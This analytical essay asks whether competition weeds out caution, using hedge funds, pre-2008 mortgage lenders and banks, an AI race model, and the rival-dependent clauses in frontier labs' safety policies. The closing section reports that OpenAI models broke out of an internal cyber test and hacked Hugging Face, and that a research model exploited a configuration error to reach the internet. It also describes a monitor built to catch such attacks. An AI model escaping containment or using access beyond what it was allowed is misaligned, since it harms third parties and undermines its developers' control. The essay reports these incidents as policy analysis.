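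### How representative these cases are

Other cautious managers survived. Omega Advisors, one of the five largest hedge fund managers in Brunnermeier and Nagel's sample, also held few technology shares and survived the boom. GMO had already survived a similar test in the late 1980s, when it owned no Japanese shares although they made up almost half of its foreign-market benchmark. Like the imaginary fund above, it lagged by ten percentage points a year for three years, but it came out far ahead when the Japanese market collapsed.

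How early a manager turned cautious mattered a lot. Grantham estimated that clients usually wait about three years, or perhaps four if they know and like the manager. GMO was two or three years early on both Japan and technology, while Dye was about four years early. Shleifer and Vishny predicted that after bad results, clients would withdraw less money from established funds than from new ones. Tiger doesn't fit that prediction well, because its clients left even though it had earned them an average of 31.7% a year for 18 years. Lock-ups, which are contracts that stop clients from leaving for a time, were uncommon because clients feared being stuck with a bad manager.

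The famous cases are also a biased sample, so they show that clients can remove a cautious manager but not how often this happens. Dye became a legend because the market turned within weeks of his departure. A manager who gave up on shares in 1996 and lost the job in 1997 would make a duller story, as would one who stayed cautious and kept every client. Some cautious managers wait much longer for vindication. About twenty years after the technology boom, GMO had been lagging for more than ten years and its clients' patience was again "wearing thin", according to Institutional Investor's *GMO Is Feeling Pain Reminiscent of the Late 1990s*.

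Broader studies confirm that clients leave funds that do badly, whether or not the managers are cautious. *Limits of Arbitrage* (Franzoni, 2026) summarises research on the 2007–2009 financial crisis, when hedge funds sold shares heavily in two waves. Clients' withdrawals and the funds' heavy borrowing explain 78% of those sales. Many of the funds had taken large risks with borrowed money, so in this case impatient clients hurt bold managers.

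Clients who chase recent returns punish caution during a boom and reward it after a crash. GMO lost a third of its assets during the boom, and its remaining assets grew more than sevenfold after the crash. Over a whole cycle, impatient clients make an industry less careful only if the boom lasts long enough to drive out cautious firms, or if the surviving firms become less cautious to avoid being driven out too.

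### Lagging a boom without betting against it

Tiger, Dye and GMO all took positions that could pay off only if the boom ended. Tiger appears to have gone furthest, as Brunnermeier and Nagel found signs that its Jaguar fund was betting that technology shares would fall. A careful AI lab, by contrast, sells its models in the same growing market as its rivals, and its revenue may still rise quickly if it spends three extra months on testing. Its funders make money, though less than they would have made elsewhere.

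The difference matters greatly for the cautious fund. Suppose it earns 7% a year while the market earns 10%. Because it lags by three points, clients withdraw 6% of its assets each year, and its gains just cover the withdrawals. After three years it is slightly larger than when it started, while a fund that matched the market has grown by a third. The cautious fund has lost market share but can stay in business indefinitely. Selection still works against it, but slowly enough for a crash, a new law or a change of fashion to intervene.

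Shleifer and Vishny noted that investors in an ordinary company can't withdraw their capital as a fund's clients can, although lenders can demand repayment. A shareholder who tires of a careful lab can only sell the shares to somebody else, and the lab keeps the money it has already raised. The lab is in danger when it needs more money, and frontier labs will need more to pay for the compute they have ordered. New funders would have to decide whether a lab was behind because it was careful or because its models were worse, much as Tiger's clients had to guess whether Robertson was early or had lost his skill.

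A careful lab also has less to gain from a crash than a cautious fund does. A fund that holds cash outperforms its rivals when share prices fall, but a slump in AI shares would make it harder for every lab to raise money, including those that had held back for safety. A serious accident at a rival might bring the careful lab new customers, as the crash brought GMO new clients, but it might also frighten funders away from the whole industry.

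## What became of careful lenders before the 2008 crisis

American mortgage lending in the years before 2007 is a good place to check whether competition weeds out careful firms. If it does, strict lenders should have lost customers to lax ones, their share prices should have lagged, and people at those firms who urged restraint should have lost influence or their jobs. Once the losses arrived, those who had held back should have had a chance to recover.

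The boom was fastest in subprime lending, or loans to people with weak credit records. Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2009) report in *Credit Booms and Lending Standards* that subprime loans rose from 9% of new mortgages in 2000 to 20%, or about $600 billion, in 2006. Economists have since examined the period's loan records, share prices and pay, but few set out to follow careful lenders, so much of the evidence about them is indirect.

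### New lenders and looser standards

US law requires most mortgage lenders in metropolitan areas to report each application they receive and whether they approved it. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues used these records to compare 379 areas from 2000 to 2006. They measured how strict lenders were mainly by the denial rate, the share of applications turned down. Lenders that specialized in subprime loans turned down about half of their applications.

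Subprime lenders were less strict where more lenders competed. After controlling for local incomes, unemployment and house prices, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of lenders (roughly a typical difference between areas) was associated with a subprime denial rate 3 percentage points lower. An equivalent increase in applications was associated with a rate 4 points lower. In the prime market, which serves borrowers with good credit records, the number of lenders made no measurable difference to denial rates.

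Newcomers seem to have influenced established lenders, whose denial rate was about 1.5 percentage points lower for every 10 percentage points of the local subprime market that newcomers held. Newcomers could also borrow at a lower rate, 2.7% against 2.9%. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues concluded that local lenders were "forced" to cut their standards to stay competitive. They found almost no sign that newcomers had picked areas where established lenders were unusually strict or lax.

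This looks like adaptation, but some of it could be selection, because lenders with more applicants count for more in the average denial rate. Suppose a town has two established lenders with 100 applicants each, and one denies 60% and the other 40%, so their average is 50%. If a newcomer takes 20 applicants from the stricter lender, their average falls to 48.9%, although neither has changed its policy. A shift like that could account for much of a 1.5-point fall, and the published figures don't separate the two effects.

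In another explanation, no bank is forced to lower its standards. Lenders check applicants partly because some have already been rejected by a bank that knew them better. When a boom brings in many first-time borrowers, a smaller share of applicants are other banks' rejects, so checking them is less profitable. Each bank then relaxes its standards because doing so is profitable, and the banking system ends up with worse loans. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues regarded their results as consistent with this theory, which would also explain why standards fell as the number of applications rose.

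The final version of the study, *Credit booms and lending standards* (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2012), puts more emphasis on demand. Its abstract links the crisis to borrowers' growing demand for loans and does not mention new lenders. It adds that lenders in fast-growing areas paid less attention to the size of a loan relative to the applicant's income. Both versions measure strictness crudely because the records contain no credit scores. The link between fast growth and loose standards looks solid, but the evidence that new lenders drove the loosening is weaker.

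Neither version includes a lender that refused to go along. Wells Fargo, a large Californian bank, comes close to being one. It declined to offer mortgages that let borrowers pay less than the interest due, so that their debt grew each month. In its 2007 annual report, the bank estimated that it had lost 2 to 4 percentage points of market share as a result, or between $60 billion and $120 billion of loans in 2006 alone. Its managers had good reason to advertise their prudence by then, and the bank made plenty of subprime loans of other kinds. But if the estimate is roughly right, caution reduced the bank's business without threatening its survival.

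### Whether careful checks still paid

Checking a borrower properly costs money, because someone has to find out whether the applicant's job is secure and the stated income is real. A bank that keeps its loans earns that money back by avoiding defaults, but a lender that sells them earns it back only if buyers pay more for well-checked loans. The investors who bought pools of mortgages saw little beyond credit scores and the terms of each loan, so securitisation may have left them unable to tell which lenders were careful.

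The best-known test of this idea, *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2008), relies on a credit score cutoff. In the 1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress had set up to buy mortgages from lenders, warned against lending to people with scores below 620. Keys and colleagues argued that private investors adopted this number as a rule of thumb. A loan to someone who scored 621 would then be easier to sell than a loan to someone who scored 619, though the two borrowers were practically identical.

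Keys and colleagues studied a sample of more than a million home loans made between 2001 and 2006. Among loans for which the borrower had supplied little proof of income, lenders securitised more than twice as many just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. The loans above 620 should have been very slightly safer, but they defaulted more often. About 5% of loans defaulted within two years on average, and the rate was roughly half a percentage point to one point higher just above 620. Keys and colleagues took this as a sign that lenders had checked these borrowers less carefully because they expected to sell the loans. Among fully documented loans, they found a similar jump in sales at a score of 600 but no jump in defaults. That fits their explanation, because the documents left less for a careful lender to discover.

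*Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules* (Bubb and Kaufman, 2011) explained the pattern differently. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had directed their guidance at lenders, and widely used loan-approval software included it. A lender following the guidance would examine an applicant with a score of 619 more closely even if it planned to keep every loan it made.

Bubb and Kaufman also objected to counting securitised loans, because a lender's incentive to check borrowers depends on the chance that it will sell a loan, not on the number it sells. Suppose a lender approves 100 people with a credit score of 619 and sells 90 of the loans, and approves 200 people with a score of 621 and sells 180. The number of securitised loans doubles at the cutoff, but the chance of a sale is 90% on both sides. Bubb and Kaufman had data that included unsold loans, and they found groups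 in which defaults jumped at a cutoff while the share sold did not. These included mortgages too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, and loans made in 2008 and 2009, after private securitisation had collapsed.

Keys and colleagues replied that this analysis mixed two separate markets. They argued that among poorly documented loans bound for private investors, both the share sold and the defaults jumped at 620. Bubb and Kaufman answered that the markets overlapped, since 18% of the ordinary-sized loans in their sample had at some time moved between the two kinds of owner. They also found it implausible that a small rise in the chance of a sale could nearly double defaults. In one lender's records, the share sold rose by 1.7 points from a base of over 90%, while defaults rose by 10 points from about 12%.

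Both sides also cited the strict rules against predatory lending that Georgia and New Jersey briefly imposed, which made some loans harder to sell. The jump at 620 shrank while the rules were in force and returned after their repeal. Keys and colleagues saw this as confirmation, but some of the rules were meant to reduce defaults directly. Georgia, for instance, made lenders certify that certain borrowers had received counselling.

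Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, argued that lenders also checked less when they could sell a loan quickly. Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, argued that the cutoffs provide no evidence about the effect of securitisation. Their criticism is strong enough that the 620 credit-score cutoff can't by itself establish that securitisation weakened screening, but it doesn't show that securitisation was harmless. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues found lower subprime denial rates where lenders sold more of their loans, and the relationship roughly doubled in strength from 2004. Easy sales may have encouraged lax lending, or lax lenders may have preferred to sell.

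### What bank shareholders rewarded

A careful bank could also suffer from a low share price, which makes it expensive to raise capital or buy competitors and gives impatient shareholders a reason to replace the management. Beltratti and Stulz (2009), in *Why Did Some Banks Perform Better During the Credit Crisis?*, studied 98 banks in 20 countries, each with assets of more than $50 billion. They ranked the banks by share performance from July 2007 to December 2008, then looked back at 2006.

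| | Average return in 2006 | Average return in the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Worst quarter of banks in the crisis | 33% | −87% |
| Best quarter of banks in the crisis | 8% | −17% |

An investment of $100 at the start of 2006 would have shrunk to about $17 in the worst group and $90 in the best, leaving out returns from the first half of 2007. But during 2006, a chief executive in the best group had to explain to shareholders why the bank was 25 percentage points behind the worst group. The contrast is smaller in a larger sample of 164 banks. Beltratti and Stulz's slides gave 2006 returns of 39% for a group that went on to lose 85%, and 25% for a group that went on to lose 16%.

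The banks that performed best during the crisis had more capital and relied more on deposits than on short-term borrowing in the money markets. Banks whose boards were more shareholder-friendly by conventional measures did worse. Beltratti and Stulz (2012), in *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis*, suggested that these boards may have encouraged risks that the market rewarded at the time. Stulz (2012) went further in a talk and said that theory gives no reason to expect well-governed banks to take less risk, since a board that serves shareholders faithfully will take the risks they want.

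A single year's rise in a bank's share price is only a rough guide to how careless the bank was. Some banks' shares rose in 2006 because of their home economies, and Beltratti and Stulz found that banks in countries with trade and income surpluses fared better later. Beltratti and Stulz also believe that investors in 2006 liked features such as a successful securitisation business without realising how dangerous they were. If so, shareholders punished caution unintentionally, by rewarding profits that came with risk.

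Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman (2015), in *Yesterday's Heroes*, reached a different view of what investors knew. They compared top managers' pay at 349 American financial firms between 1992 and 2008. After adjusting for each firm's size and line of business, they found that riskier firms paid more. A firm whose share price had been one standard deviation more sensitive to the market paid its managers about a quarter of a standard deviation more the following year. Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and the mortgage lender Countrywide were among the firms that paid highly, while Wells Fargo's pay was low or moderate.

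Many people blamed such pay for the risks. Cheng and colleagues argued that the causation ran the other way, because managers who are paid partly in shares want more money if the shares are volatile. A firm's riskiness in the year it went public still helped to predict its pay years later. Riskier firms also earned more on their assets, and professional investors owned larger stakes in them. This suggests that at least some of the best-informed funders understood the risk and wanted it. But the study measures risk by movements in share prices and has no data on loan quality, and professional investors may have put up with the risk to get the higher earnings.

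Evidence from a longer period favours the view that shareholders overlooked the danger. In *Credit Expansion and Neglected Crash Risk*, Baron and Xiong examined 20 developed economies from 1920 to 2012 and found that rapid growth in bank lending made a crash in bank shares more likely. Investors who saw this coming would have paid less for the shares and so earned more on average as compensation for the risk, but investors actually earned less. After lending booms above the 95th percentile, the predicted return on bank shares over the next three years was 37.3% below that on safe investments. Booms of that size are rare, so the estimate depends heavily on a small number of episodes. The figures also cover whole national banking industries, so they cannot show whether investors preferred careless banks to careful ones within a country.

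*Why Does Fast Loan Growth Predict Poor Performance for Banks?*, a 2018 study by Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Robert Prilmeier and René Stulz, compares US banks from 1973 to 2014. Banks in the top quarter for loan growth over three years had significantly worse share returns over the next three than banks in the bottom quarter. They also became less profitable and had to set aside more money for bad loans. The three economists concluded that the banks, outside analysts and investors had all been too optimistic about the new loans. A bank can also grow fast because it has found good borrowers, so fast growth does not always mean careless lending. On average, though, the market seems to have overvalued growth and undervalued restraint.

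### Risk managers with and without power

Inside a bank, caution is largely the job of risk managers, who can object to a loan or a trade but may not be able to stop it. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli tested whether risk managers' standing matters. They scored about 70 large American banking groups on factors such as whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Groups with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans and better share returns during it. From 1995 to 2010, groups with higher scores also had higher profits relative to assets.

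That last result counts against the claim that caution is a handicap, because it suggests that the benefits of strong risk managers exceeded their costs over a full cycle. But directors who give a risk officer real authority may be careful in other ways too, and the study cannot fully separate the officer's influence from theirs.

HBOS is the notorious case of the opposite arrangement. The bank was formed in 2001 from Halifax, Britain's largest mortgage lender, and Bank of Scotland, and it set out to take business from the country's biggest banks. In late 2004 its chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed Paul Moore, the head of group regulatory risk. Moore told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that he had warned the board that the bank was growing too fast and that its controls had not kept up with its sales culture. According to Moore, the person who then took charge of risk had never worked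 as a risk manager. Crosby, by then deputy chairman of Britain's financial regulator, denied the allegations but resigned from that post.

In *An accident waiting to happen* (2013), the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that HBOS's central risk department was weak by design. The department's directors lacked experience of the work and knew their chances of promotion lay elsewhere in the bank. HBOS's corporate division lost about £25 billion on its loans between 2008 and 2011.

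Moore's story fits the idea that competition removes cautious people, but not as neatly as retellings suggest. Much of his work concerned how the bank sold products to households, while the largest losses came from lending to companies, especially on commercial property. HBOS said it had dismissed him for other reasons, and its auditor, KPMG, reviewed his claims and sided with the bank. The commission's finding about the department as a whole is better evidence than his dismissal, because ambitious managers could learn that objecting to loans was unlikely to advance their careers without seeing anyone sacked.

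In July 2007 the *Financial Times* asked Charles Prince, who ran Citigroup, about loans to private equity firms, which borrow heavily to buy companies. Those loans had become very large and very lenient. Prince said that things would get complicated when the money dried up, but that as long as the music was playing, "you've got to get up and dance". The remark is often misread as a confession about subprime mortgages. Henry Paulson, then US Treasury secretary, recalled in his memoir *On the Brink* that a few weeks before the interview Prince had asked him whether regulators could order banks not to take such risks. Prince later told the official American inquiry into the crisis that no bank could stop this lending on its own and expect to keep its place in the business.

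Prince plainly saw a danger in the loans but felt unable to pull back alone. However, the losses that led to his departure in November 2007 came mainly from about $43 billion of securities backed by subprime mortgages that Citigroup had kept. These securities had the highest credit ratings, and Citigroup's managers regarded them as almost free of risk. Prince said he learned the size of the holdings only that September. Competitive pressure explains the loans better than it explains these holdings.

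### Whether the bankers knew

The same doubt applies to the industry as a whole. Competition overrode bankers' caution if they privately thought mortgages were dangerous and carried on for fear of falling behind, but they had little caution to override if they thought mortgages were safe.

Many bank chief executives seem to have believed in what they were doing, because they didn't reduce their holdings in their own banks ahead of the crash and lost heavily. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) reports this, and found no evidence that banks did better in the crisis when their chief executives' wealth was more closely tied to that of shareholders, and some evidence that they did worse. Keeping their shares doesn't prove they were confident, however, since selling can alarm the market. Some executives had also already taken out a great deal, and could lose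 heavily in 2008 and still be far richer for having taken the risks. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated in *The Wages of Failure* (2010) that the top five executives at Bear Stearns had together received about $1.4 billion from cash bonuses and share sales since 2000, and those at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion.

In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong compared the home purchases and sales of about 400 mid-level managers in mortgage securitisation with those of lawyers and of analysts who covered other industries. Nobody monitors these personal decisions, so they should reveal private opinions about the housing market. The securitisation managers did not sell before prices fell, and on average they were no more cautious than the others. Some groups of them were especially keen to buy second homes or larger ones between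 2004 and 2006.

The managers' home purchases count against the theory that they copied the crowd to protect their reputations, at least for this group, because that theory requires them to have had doubts that they ignored. The managers also don't look much like Rajan's bankers, who knowingly hide bad loans while times are good. The purchases are imperfect evidence, though, because people need somewhere to live, and a manager might have doubted the loans in Florida while trusting house prices in New York.

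Competition could still have made the industry less careful through selection, even if nobody suppressed a doubt. If half of all lenders believed that house prices could not fall across the whole country, and the other half thought they might, the optimists would lend more and grow faster. A rising share of loans would then reflect their opinion, even if nobody changed their mind. The housing evidence shows that optimism was widespread among the staff, but not whether pessimists had once been common and lost out.

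### Who gained after the crash

Some cautious banks did very well. JPMorgan Chase had avoided several of the most dangerous mortgage investments, and in 2008 it bought Bear Stearns and the banking business of Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail. Wells Fargo bought Wachovia, which had weakened itself by buying a big lender of the kind of mortgage Wells Fargo had refused to make. By early 2012 Wells Fargo was making about a third of all new American mortgages, having regained many times over the 2 to 4 percentage points of market share it gave up in the boom.

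Years of restraint had left Lloyds TSB, a British bank with a reputation for prudence, strong enough to take over HBOS, a failing competitor, in January 2009. It acquired HBOS's bad loans in the process, and it needed so much public money that the government ended up with about 43% of its shares. Governments also kept many careless banks from failing. Citigroup received more help from American taxpayers than either JPMorgan Chase or Wells Fargo did, and it remained one of their largest competitors.

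Shareholders of careful lenders did benefit, but mostly by losing less than others. In Beltratti and Stulz's sample, the best-performing quarter of banks still lost a sixth of their value by the end of 2008, while the worst quarter lost seven-eighths. The study of loan growth since 1973 suggests that slow-growing banks usually overtake fast-growing ones in share returns within a few years, but it doesn't show that they win back customers.

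A crash also doesn't reliably remove the banks that caused it or teach them to behave differently. *This Time Is the Same* (Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, 2011) compared the crisis that began in 2007 with the one in 1998, when Russia defaulted and a large hedge fund nearly collapsed. Banks whose shares did badly in 1998 tended to do badly again in the later crisis and were more likely to fail, which suggests that they had kept the business models that made them vulnerable rather than learned from the experience. Selection can only act on lasting traits, and riskiness was apparently one, but the 1998 crisis had not selected against it strongly enough to matter.

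The step with the strongest support here in the claim that competition selects against caution is that the industry became less cautious on average, since standards clearly dropped. There is decent evidence that lenders lost some business by being strict, and that shareholders paid more for banks that later proved fragile. The weakest step is that money and customers moved from careful banks to careless ones. None of these studies traces that movement during the boom, and much of the decline in standards could have come from existing lenders loosening their policies and from a shared belief that house prices would keep rising.

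How long a lender could wait probably depended on its other sources of income and funding. Wells Fargo could give up part of the mortgage market because it had many other businesses and millions of depositors, few of whom knew or cared what kinds of home loan it refused to make. A specialist subprime lender that depended on selling loans to Wall Street had no other income or funding to rely on if it turned borrowers away.

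## How a lab's safety rules come to depend on its rivals

Several frontier labs say in their published safety policies that their rivals' actions can affect their own rules. This makes the influence of competitors easier to see than it was among mortgage lenders, where economists had to infer from loan records whether competition had loosened standards. A lab that changes its rules because of its rivals is adapting, and it can do so long before the market punishes it for being careful.

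### A race with one winner

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system causes no disaster, so a level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

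A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 minus its enmity toward that rival, where enmity ranges from 0 to 1. A team with an enmity of 1 therefore considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then settle on the same level of safety:

safety = maximum capability ÷ (number of teams × enmity)

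If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose 1 and there is no risk. With two teams, a maximum capability of 1 and an enmity of 1, safety is 0.5. A team that cut its safety by 0.01 from there would raise its chance of winning by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.5, so the team would gain about 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and each of those wins would be worth 0.01 less, so it would also lose 0.005. The gain and loss cancel, so neither team can do better by changing its safety.

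If every team knows every team's capability and enmity is 1, the runner-up would rather win with almost no safety than lose, so the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. A leader that is ahead by 0.1 can have a safety level of at most 0.1. The average lead is a third of the maximum capability with two teams and a sixth with five.

| Chance of disaster (maximum capability 1) | Two teams | Five teams |
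|---|---|---|
| Capabilities unknown, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| Capabilities unknown, enmity 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Capabilities known to all, enmity 1 | 67% | 83% |

Extra teams increase the danger because each is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making its own victory unsafe. Enmity increases it because the more a team objects to a rival's success, the more it gains by beating that rival. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that information can also increase the danger. The danger shrinks when skill matters more than cutting corners. For example, if the maximum capability is 2 instead of 1, two hostile teams that know nothing about each other choose full safety.

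The model has no funders, so a careful team cannot run out of money, and it has no customers who would pay more for a safe product. The teams also race only once. If they raced repeatedly, each could stay cautious for as long as the others did. Every loss of caution in the model is adaptation, because no team fails or shrinks before the race ends.

The model also implies that a team with a narrow lead will cut safety, as will the teams behind it. The 2026 experiment *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found that the pressure to cut safety fell on those who were losing. For real labs, the size of the gap may matter as much as who is in front.

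### From a promise to pause to a conditional one

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The commitment did not depend on what other labs did.

Anthropic hoped that other labs would copy its safety policy. In a post about the policy's record, Anthropic (2026) pointed out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. If Anthropic's example was the reason, those labs adapted to a rival by becoming more careful, at least in their written policies. A framework requires little of a lab until a model reaches a level at which the lab has to act.

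Anthropic revised the policy three times before it gave up the commitment. In October 2024 it replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the danger level, and it lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) explained that the shorter interval had led to rushed testing, and admitted that it had finished one round three days late. In May 2025 it narrowed a security standard to exclude protection against sophisticated insiders, and put the standard into effect the same month. It reasoned that theft by a few employees added little to the risks the standard addressed. These revisions loosened the company's obligations, but its stated reasons were about testing and threats, so the changes are poor evidence that it was adapting to rivals.

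The rewrite of 24 February 2026 is much better evidence. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and that the careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it was responding to a loss it expected.

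Rivals were only part of the explanation. Anthropic had found that its tests often could not settle whether a model had reached a danger level. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they could help someone make a weapon. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models had arrived by the time the trials finished. The US government had also moved more slowly on safety than Anthropic had hoped. And some safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

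Anthropic's old policy required it to stop if it reached a level whose safeguards it could not provide. Competition explains why the company would not simply do so, though not why tests are ambiguous or why spies are hard to keep out. Anthropic says it met the earlier requirements at a reasonable cost, and it withdrew the promise to stop before it had to meet the expensive ones.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that every developer of models that could take over the work of top research teams make a strong case that not even a hostile state could use or steal them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, complete records of its development work and published risk reports, all of which it could deliver without meeting the standard it recommends.

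Anthropic can now also justify going ahead by arguing that its systems add relatively little to the danger that other labs' systems already pose, which it calls marginal risk analysis. If such an argument plays a major part in a decision, the company must describe how its safeguards compare with competitors' and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who oversee its public mission. It must also admit when it thinks a model is dangerous in absolute terms.

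### What Anthropic promised about its competitors

Appendix A of the policy sets out three situations in which rivals' behaviour determines what Anthropic must do. Two depend on what the company calls a highly capable model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress.

The appendix first covers the case in which Anthropic leads. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will delay development and release until it has made that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. This is close to how the leader behaves in the race model, where its lead limits its safety. The promise may seldom apply, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

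Anthropic also promises to match or exceed its competitors' protections, and to delay until it can. This promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can show that the risk is contained. A rival that improves its safeguards knows that Anthropic has promised to keep up, which resembles the conditional restraint that repeated races make possible. However, the promise no longer applies if even one of these competitors cannot show that the risk is contained.

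In the remaining case, which Anthropic calls "general upleveling", one competitor adopts a safeguard significantly better than Anthropic's own, and Anthropic could do the same at a similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to catch up, but it does not promise to delay anything in the meantime.

Suppose Anthropic and two other labs are within two months of one another, and one of its competitors has weak safeguards. Anthropic would have no clear lead, and not all of its competitors would be careful, so neither of its promises to delay would apply. Competition also puts the most pressure on safety in this situation. Tech Trenches said in the title of its critique that Anthropic had kept every promise it could afford.

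Anthropic replies that a pause by one lab could leave the world less safe, because reckless developers would then lead. It also argues that it could have kept the old wording by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, and that it was more honest to admit what it could not do alone. The argument about honesty is persuasive, but the one about a pause depends on facts that Anthropic cannot easily check, such as how much safety research it would lose by falling behind and how much a pause would influence other labs or governments.

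Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In April 2026 it added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so, which it called a clarification. This leaves the decision to the company's managers, who did not have that discretion under the 2023 promise.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, redefined a highly capable model. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the overall rate of progress. Constant progress does not count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI. The definition determines when the promises to delay can apply. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), METR,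 a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That would put the company close to the doubling threshold if the gain shows up in the overall rate of progress.

### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI made its safety rules depend on its rivals ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

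The clause rests on a different argument from Anthropic's. If a rival's model will already help anyone make a weapon, a filter on OpenAI's model prevents less harm, because a criminal can use the rival's. This argument applies only to misuse. If the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, a rival's carelessness does not make OpenAI's model safer. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

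Google DeepMind reserved more discretion. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it described its safeguards as recommendations for the industry, which would protect society only if all the relevant organisations applied them. It said that whether it adopted them itself might depend on whether others did. It did not commit to confirming what a rival had done or to staying more careful than the least careful lab.

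| | What a rival has to do | What the lab may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Stay close behind, or lack strong safeguards | Go ahead without the promised delay |
| OpenAI | Release a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Weaken its own, if overall risk does not meaningfully rise |
| Google DeepMind | Fail to adopt similar protocols | Leave its own recommendations unadopted |

These clauses are permissions that a lab may never use. OpenAI's use of its clause would be the easiest to detect, because the company has to announce it. All three clauses require the lab to know how careful its rivals are, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell. In the race model, teams become less safe when they know more about their rivals' capabilities. Knowing more about rivals' safeguards could instead make labs safer, because a lab that is willing to match its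 rivals' caution needs proof of that caution.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

Later in 2026, OpenAI acted more cautiously than its clause might suggest. In July, two of its models broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it was slowing work on Astra, an unreleased model, because it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities (Constantin, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, 2026). Under OpenAI's framework, a model is critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help.

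OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave both developments as the company's reasons for slowing down. OpenAI had imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement learning for its latest deployment models. In this form of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold, while smaller runs and evaluations continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*.

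OpenAI also introduced a system that monitors its models' internal activity and tool use for signs of an attack. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and staff then have another 30 to stop the activity unless they can rule out that it is malicious. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*, the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, or one extra chip for every five. She thought this might eventually force OpenAI to raise its prices. Unlike the pause, this expense continues for as long as the monitoring does.

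OpenAI was training its most capable models again by September, though possibly not the run it had put on hold. It then had to stop again after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October, after an 11-day pause.

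These pauses were cautious steps taken despite competition. OpenAI did not wait for a competitor to stop or cite competitors as a reason to continue. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

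But OpenAI had strong reasons to hold back. Its models had just attacked another business, and a second attack could have brought lawsuits or new laws. The 2025 version of its framework also required it to halt development of a critical model until it had worked out adequate safeguards, so a rule written in advance may have done what Anthropic's original promise was meant to do. Anthropic and Meta disclosed hacks by their own models at about the same time, but ABC News noted that only OpenAI's had escaped from a closed test. Competition did not prevent a few weeks' restraint after a serious scare, but a lab that had to hold back for a year when nothing had gone wrong would be under much greater pressure.

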